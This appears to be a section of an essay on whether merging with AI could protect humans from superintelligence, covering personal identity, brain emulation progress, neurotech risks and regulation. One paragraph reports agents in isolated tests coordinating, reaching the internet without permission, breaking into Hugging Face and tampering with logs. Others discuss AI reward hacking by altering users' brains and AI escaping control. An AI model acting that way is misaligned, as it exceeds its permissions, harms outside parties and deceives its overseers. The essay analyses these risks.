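A scan raises a problem that gradual replacement avoids. Suppose technicians record Dave's brain without harming it and start an emulation. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body and will naturally claim his house and his friends. If DigiDave is only a copy in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original would make him Dave.

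One response is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. On this view, Dave continues as BioDave if BioDave survives the scan, and as DigiDave if he doesn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to another body, which may have made no difference to DigiDave's own thoughts.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, offered a more radical response in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He considered a person whose brain hemispheres go into two different bodies, each of which wakes up with the person's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the patient had survived. It would be odd if the second transplant's success turned survival into death. Yet the patient can't be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection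 and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. One person can stand in that relation to two successors.

Parfit also imagined a teletransporter that sends a replica to Mars but leaves the traveller on Earth with a failing heart. The replica promises to love the traveller's wife, raise his children and finish his book. Parfit argued that dying in these circumstances is about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, the case for merging can hold even if the merged being is not the same person, as long as it inherits enough of that person's mind.

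Many people would find the promise of a replica a poor substitute for living. A replica is an even worse remedy for obsolescence, because BioDave gets off the table as slow as he was before. DigiDave might keep up with the machines, but he would also be one more digital mind for BioDave to compete with.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before trying one. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading, and would happily choose it over staying in a biological body that was falling further behind.

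### Schneider's two objections

The American philosopher Susan Schneider thinks enthusiasts for merging have taken too much for granted. She makes her case in her book *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). If AI can't be conscious, she argues, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would end their life as a conscious being, leaving a "zombie" that behaved as before but felt nothing.

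Chalmers's thought experiment answers this only for perfect duplicates. Real chips would only approximate neurons, and a chip meant to enhance someone would be designed to do things their neurons never did. In her book, Schneider proposes testing the chips by temporarily replacing a small part of a volunteer's brain with one and asking whether the volunteer has lost any experience, such as part of the visual field. A reported loss that engineers could never repair would count strongly against the chip. A report of no loss would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a chip that copied the neurons well enough would produce that report even if some experience had been lost.

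Schneider's other objection applies even if chips can be conscious. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, then years later one that connects them to the internet, and keeps going. She asks at what point they would stop being themselves. After too many changes, the person could have ended their own life without anyone noticing, including the being who woke up from the last operation.

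Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete overhaul of the mind if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Childhood supports his view, since a four-year-old becomes an adult with vastly greater abilities and almost none of the same memories, and parents don't mourn the child as dead. But that change takes many years, and Kurzweil expects the mind to grow a millionfold within roughly a decade of the first link between cortex and cloud. At 1% a month, that growth would take about 116 years. On Parfit's view, survival in the sense that matters could become a matter of degree with such rapid change, and the person might keep rather little of it.

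Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. In a passage Schneider quotes, he compares a person to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists while the water constantly changes. He also writes that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. That is an exaggeration, since most neurons in the cortex keep the same DNA for life, but much of a brain's material does turn over while the person remains.

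Schneider replies that a pattern can't be enough, because it can exist in two places at once. Her example is Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose dying hero, Jake Sullivan, pays a company to move his mind into an android. He wakes up in the scanner still dying, while an android with his memories goes on to live his life. According to Nautilus, a defender of the pattern view could rule out such copies by adding that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Schneider thinks this requirement would rule out surviving by any kind of uploading.

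Her conclusion seems too broad. The requirement excludes Jake's android, but a brain whose neurons were replaced by chips one by one, inside the same skull, would follow as continuous a path as any other brain. Kurzweil's cloud-connected cortex also adds to a living brain rather than copying it, so the harder question about survival arises later, when that brain dies and the machine part keeps running. On a biological theory, the person dies with the brain, and the rest of the mind continues without them. On a psychological theory, the person may live on if their memories and character had spread into the machine part by then.

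Schneider argues that merging might kill a person, though she doesn't show that it would. Nobody knows how much change a person could survive, and a mistake would be fatal and hard to detect. That is a strong reason for a healthy person to wait, but a much weaker one for somebody who will die soon anyway.

### Is a phone already part of the mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They described Inga, who wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks up the address there before he sets off. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. If a process would count as mental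 inside the head, they saw no good reason to exclude it for being outside.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers didn't count everything a person might consult as part of the mind. They counted Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this condition was essential.

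A phone's contact list comes close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot mostly fails them. A sensible user checks its answers for errors, much of what it produces is new to the user, and its owner can replace the underlying model overnight. An assistant that had accurately stored someone's notes and decisions for years would come closer to meeting them, but only for the notes and decisions themselves, because its reasoning with them would still look like someone else's work.

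Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny that even Otto's notebook is part of his mind. They argue that an object doesn't become part of a process merely by interacting with it. For example, warm air in a room makes a thermostat's metal strip bend, but the air isn't part of the bending.

Even if the extended mind thesis is right, it gives little support to the idea that merging would rescue us. Otto's notebook lets him do what Inga can already do from memory, and calling it part of his mind doesn't help him find the museum any faster. The same weakness applies when Kurzweil counts machine computation as our own. Clark and Chalmers were writing about beliefs and other mental states, and did not claim that Otto's consciousness extended into the notebook. Losing the notebook would be something like a brain injury for Otto, but having it wouldn't keep him alive after his brain died.

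### How far has brain emulation come?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain, which means producing the right outputs by any means, from emulating one, which means producing them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. But if it were asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, while an accurate emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. Psychological theories of survival therefore require an emulation.

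Building a brain emulation starts with a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. AI programs trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest or most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All | Whole body; crawls and follows simple cues |
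| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All, in both sexes | About 127,000 simplified neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

The fruit fly figure comes from the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord and includes 125 million connections. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* by MRC LMB, a British laboratory that took part. The human sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy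 operation, and people have fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

The best-known model of the fly brain, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, shows what a wiring map can and can't do. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map determines which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and a single number sets the strength of every synapse. The researchers tuned that number so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would activate a neuron that extends its feeding tube. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a real brain behaves.

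In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, connected a model of this kind to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and looked for food. Many people on social media soon claimed that scientists had uploaded a fly. Preserving Hope's blog post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejected the claim, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project "still very much a work-in-progress". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company hadn't released the new part, the link between brain and body, and that it plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The virtual fly is impressive engineering, but it has a typical fly's wiring without any particular fly's memories, and memories are what a person would most want to keep.

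A map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to emulate it. Scientists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later they still have no faithful emulation of its 300 neurons. Researchers found one reason when they stimulated the worm's neurons individually and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

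Computing power is less of an obstacle. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips in 2024, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has 26 billion synapses. But nobody has a full wiring map of a human or mouse brain, so the modellers had to estimate most of the connections. A newer Stanford project aims to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that only learned to predict brain activity would be a simulation.

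Brain maps are getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Asimov Press now puts it at about $100 million and five years, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels that distinguish neurons, and AI that does most of the checking. At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost roughly $120 billion, though human neurons are larger and would probably cost more to map. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives May 2026 estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

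Scientists still don't know which details an emulation needs. The connections and the type of each cell might be enough, or it might also need the receptors at each synapse, the supporting cells and the rules by which connections change with experience. Recordings from living brains could help settle this, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Light scatters too much in brain tissue for microscopes to record that share of a mouse's neurons, let alone a person's. For large brains, researchers will have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, and small errors might add up to a different personality.

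The methods that are advancing fastest all start by slicing a dead brain, and they lead towards the destructive scan that makes Chalmers hesitate. His safer alternative has barely begun, since no one has replaced even a single neuron in a living person's brain with an artificial equivalent.

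## Would merging protect people from superintelligent AI?

A person who merged with an AI and survived would still have to live alongside the AI in their head and every other AI. Altman hoped for "one team" whose members all care about each other, but that depends on the machines' goals. Physically connecting a person to an AI wouldn't guarantee that the AI cooperates with them.

### Does a link give an AI human aims?

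An AI system gets its aims from its training. If developers knew how to make a system reliably act in the interests of the person it was linked to, they could do the same for a system on an ordinary computer, and nobody would need an implant to be safe from it. If they don't know how, the link connects a person's brain to a machine that may have other aims.

A link between a user's brain and an AI could let the AI detect directly whether the user was content. If developers rewarded the AI whenever a sensor in the brain registered satisfaction, it could earn the reward by giving the user what they wanted, or by changing the user's brain until they wanted whatever it provided. Making that change through a screen alone would be slow and difficult, but electrodes that stimulate the brain might make it the easier option. Developers could also design the AI to stop working if its user died, which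 would give it a reason to keep the user alive but no reason to leave them free.

In Truthdig, Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about the AI industry, argues that Altman's "one team," taken literally, would require humans to become digital beings, because a superintelligence can't become a biological human. But people already belong to one species and have always fought each other. Digital people and AI systems could also fight over the chips and electricity they would both need.

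Most AI systems would have no human partner. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. They coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Brain implants in OpenAI's researchers would not have changed these agents' aims. AI systems doing research at a leading developer could also vastly outnumber its staff, so even if every employee merged with one, nearly all the others would have no human partner.

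Merged people might still defend everyone else against hostile machines, but they would be weaker than those machines if a human joined to an AI becomes less capable than an AI alone.

### Who would control the link?

Merging in Kurzweil's sense needs a link that carries signals both ways, and whoever controls the incoming signals could influence the user's thoughts. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) gives the example of a paralysed person whose implant guides a robotic arm. The implant detects the person's conscious intentions and also preparatory signals they are unaware of. The same access could let a system steer choices to benefit a third party within milliseconds, before the user knew that anything had influenced them. Users might mistake this influence for their own change of mind, and so not question it as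 they could an advertisement.

Today's devices can do very little of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that decoders can't read arbitrary thoughts without long training and the user's cooperation, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus. Implants that write to the brain are cruder still, though some sleep headbands already run a continuous loop of measuring brain waves and playing sounds to alter them. More useful devices would also be more dangerous, because a link that could put ideas into someone's mind could probably put desires there too.

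The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, raised a similar concern in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* in September 2026. The group warns that AI combined with neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states, tailor its influence to each person and shape their thinking through constant feedback, though it says these abilities are still unevenly developed. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged access to advanced AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Decision-makers with two-way implants would be easier targets.

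Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose treating such systems as fiduciaries. The law requires doctors and lawyers to be loyal, careful and discreet because their clients can't easily check what they do. Engineers would use a "guardian" model to help build the same duties into the AI, and legislation and outside oversight would reinforce those duties. This seems a good defence against a company that wants to sell influence over its customers, but it is much weaker against a superintelligence, because the guardian would itself have to be trustworthy and able to catch misbehaviour by a system that might be far more capable. Developers who could build such a guardian would already have solved much of the problem of making AI safe.

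UNESCO's bioethics chief, Dafna Feinholz, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Altman. She told UN News (2025) that the more people surrender to the superiority of these tools, "the more we are going to be taken over".

### Could closer links make AI safer?

People supervise AI mainly by reading what it writes, and Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A direct link might help by cutting the delay between a machine's question and a person's answer from seconds to milliseconds. It might also let a supervisor sense that a plan was going wrong before they could explain why.

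Faster signals between brains and computers wouldn't help human supervisors who couldn't understand an AI's plan. A two-way link would also compromise their independence, because their thoughts would pass through the system they were supervising.

The more promising hope is that brain signals could show an AI what people value. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't write it down. An AI with enough brain data might express a user's wishes better than the user could. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research plan by neuroscientists and AI researchers, treats the brain as a model for safe AI because people can cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. One of its proposals is to fine-tune AI systems, or train them further, on recordings of brain activity.

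If this worked, everyone could benefit without merging. Researchers could record volunteers and use the results to train systems for the whole population. The devices would only need to read the brain, so the AI would gain no new way to manipulate anyone. (A device that only reads can't add to anyone's thinking, though, so it wouldn't save people from falling behind.)

Brain signals might also mislead an AI about what people want. A dieter who sees a cake may want it intensely and still prefer an assistant that doesn't order it. An AI would have to distinguish what people crave from what they approve of on reflection, which people themselves often find hard. Even if an AI understood its user's values perfectly, that wouldn't make it safer for other people if the user were a dictator and they were his subjects.

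### Who would be protected?

Only about one person in 250 million has a Neuralink implant. To protect humanity, a merger would have to reach almost everyone, including people who are too ill for surgery or live far from a hospital. A surgical team could treat 1,250 people a year by operating on five a day for 250 days. Treating eight billion people within ten years would take 640,000 such teams. At $10,000 each, which would be cheap for brain surgery, the operations would cost $80 trillion in total, well over half of the world's annual economic output.

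Robots could reduce the cost of surgery, and devices that don't need surgery could spread much faster. *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026) reports that in December 2025 American regulators approved the first prescription brain stimulator for home use. It treats depression, but no similar device yet connects a person's thoughts to an AI.

If merging did make people much more capable, those who declined would face pressure to change their minds. Once half of a city's lawyers had a brain link that let them prepare a case in an hour, the other lawyers would lose clients, even if no one ordered them to have the operation. Armies might apply the pressure more directly. *AI as IA* (2025) cites reports that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain-computer interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions. Soldiers might find it hard to refuse such devices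 if their rivals had them.

The Hyperdimensional essay predicts that merged people will outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so". Its author is deeply sceptical of regulation but concludes that governments would have to protect those who opt out, because markets wouldn't. This weakens the case for merging, because a government that could secure a decent life for people surpassed by merged humans might be able to do the same for people surpassed by machines. Fewer people would then need to merge.

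A citizens' jury in Britain also raised the problem of pressure. In March 2026, the country's data protection regulator had 20 people discuss neurotechnology over three online sessions. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the jurors supported medical uses and devices that detect tired drivers. They opposed monitoring how well workers or students concentrate, partly because employers and schools have so much power that few people could really opt out. They also wanted stricter testing for devices that send signals to the brain than for devices that only read it. Twenty people can't represent a country, but their distinction between the two kinds of device is sensible.

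### What do current rules cover?

The broadest rules are international and not binding. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that the Recommendation asks governments to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, restrict the use of brain data to nudge people, and ban marketing to people while they sleep. A brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions adds that workers should use such devices only voluntarily and be able to stop at any time, and that healthy children should not use them to improve their performance.

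These rules would address much of the pressure to merge if governments enforced them. Indirect pressure would be the hardest to prohibit, since a competitor's better results can be enough to create it. In an October 2026 report, the UN Secretary-General called for bans on coercive neurotechnology and, according to dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026), warned that courts might one day use signals from a gaming headset as evidence against its owner.

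Binding law is patchier and mostly concerns data. Chile's Supreme Court gave the first judgment of its kind in August 2023, as José Muñoz recounts in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a brain-wave headset from the American company Emotiv. His free licence didn't let him access his own recordings, and the company kept recordings in its cloud even after users deleted their accounts. The court ruled that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights by failing to protect his brain data. Girardi could stop using the headset, but someone who had come to rely on a company's cloud for part of their memory would find it much harder to leave.

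The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* in November 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, but only case by case. According to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, ten states had drafted laws on brain data by March 2026 and four had passed them. Colorado was the first, but its law covers such data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. A company that used brain signals to influence customers it had already identified might fall outside the law.

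California has gone further for workers. From 1 January 2027, employers in the state may not use AI-powered surveillance tools to collect employees' brain data or infer their emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring*. The law makes exceptions for safety and for some federal requirements, including defence contracts, and caps penalties at $500 per violation. The European Union's AI Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance*. These rules can stop employers from spying on staff through their implants, but they don't clearly stop employers from preferring to hire people who have implants.

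Elsewhere, brain data often has no special status. British law doesn't automatically give it the extra protection that health records receive, and India's new data protection rules have no separate category for it, according to ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026).

Such laws could restrain companies and governments that wanted to exploit a link. They would offer little protection against an AI system that had escaped human control, because fines and court orders would not deter it.

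### Is merging a form of extinction?

Torres thinks the most extreme merger would bring about the disaster it is supposed to prevent, because if everyone became software, no biological humans would be left, just as if a superintelligence had killed everyone. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", meaning someone who thinks humanity should die out and give way to some kind of "posthuman". In *The Nation*, Torres adds that uploaded minds would never age and could exchange memories and personality traits directly, which might dissolve the boundaries between individuals. Torres argues that such beings would count as a new species.

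Torres also fears for uploaded individuals, since they would never age and a tyrant could torture them forever. Torres writes that, by Altman's own account, people who refuse to merge would be enslaved. This stretches Altman's 2016 remark about enslavement, which concerned a future in which nobody merges, not a minority who refuse.

Defenders of merging can reply that the end of a species is not always a tragedy. The apes from which humans descend have vanished, and few people mourn them. Altman wrote that people will be the first species to design their own descendants, and the roboticist Hans Moravec called machine descendants our "mind children". Parents usually hope that their children will outlive and outdo them. On this view, humanity continues as long as its descendants keep what people care about, such as love, curiosity and justice. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is compatible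 with this view, because it concerns the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, not of *Homo sapiens* in particular.

The reply is persuasive if people change gradually and willingly and nobody dies. But it is no comfort to people who refuse to merge and are then pushed aside by the successors, just as it would be no comfort to a murdered parent that the killer was their child. The reply also depends on the successors keeping human values, which they might not do for long if they could edit their own personalities.

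Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone has to merge. If humanity consists in its values, an AI that had fully absorbed those values could continue humanity without containing any human minds. People who don't find this reassuring care about something besides values, most likely living people and their families.

### The alternatives and the time they need

Merging is one of several strategies for surviving superintelligence, and each makes an assumption about how much time is left.

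| Strategy | What has to happen | Time it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | A powerful, safe interface reaches most people, and the AI at the other end is trustworthy | Decades at the historical pace of implants, or less if AI speeds up the engineering |
| Slowing or limiting AI | Companies and governments agree on limits and can check compliance | Enough to reach agreement before AI research accelerates, perhaps only a year or so |
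| Making AI safe, with people as they are | Researchers learn to give AI reliable aims and to check that they succeeded | Unknown, but no longer than superintelligence takes to arrive |
| Raising human intelligence biologically | More able people grow up, or treatments for adults appear, and they solve AI safety | At least twenty years for embryo selection, plus time for the research |

Limits on AI would have to come early. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace ordinary policymaking, so they want governments to prepare. As a first step, governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure.

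Slowing down would postpone new medicines and other benefits, and it could let a developer that ignored the limits take the lead. But it is the only one of the four strategies that creates time for the others. A country that hoped its citizens would eventually merge with AI would have as much reason to support a slowdown as one that never wanted them to.

A great advantage of making AI safe is that it could protect people who never have an operation. The work might also succeed quickly, because AI can help. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already produced better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. However, nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee AI, and a system with bad aims could pass them on to the successors it helps to build. If researchers fail to make AI safe, merging won't protect people either, because the AI they link to would also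 be unsafe.

Some people who are pessimistic about AI safety, including Yudkowsky, would rather make humans more intelligent first. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including adding organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The paper argues that replacing parts of the brain is less promising than adding to it, because the skull leaves little room and replacements couldn't keep growing to match AI. No one has yet used an organoid to make a healthy person more intelligent.

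Biological enhancement wouldn't give an AI access to anyone's brain, and the enhanced people would probably keep recognisably human motives. But some of them might use their talents to build more dangerous AI. Embryo selection would also require someone to hold AI back for at least two decades while the children grow up.
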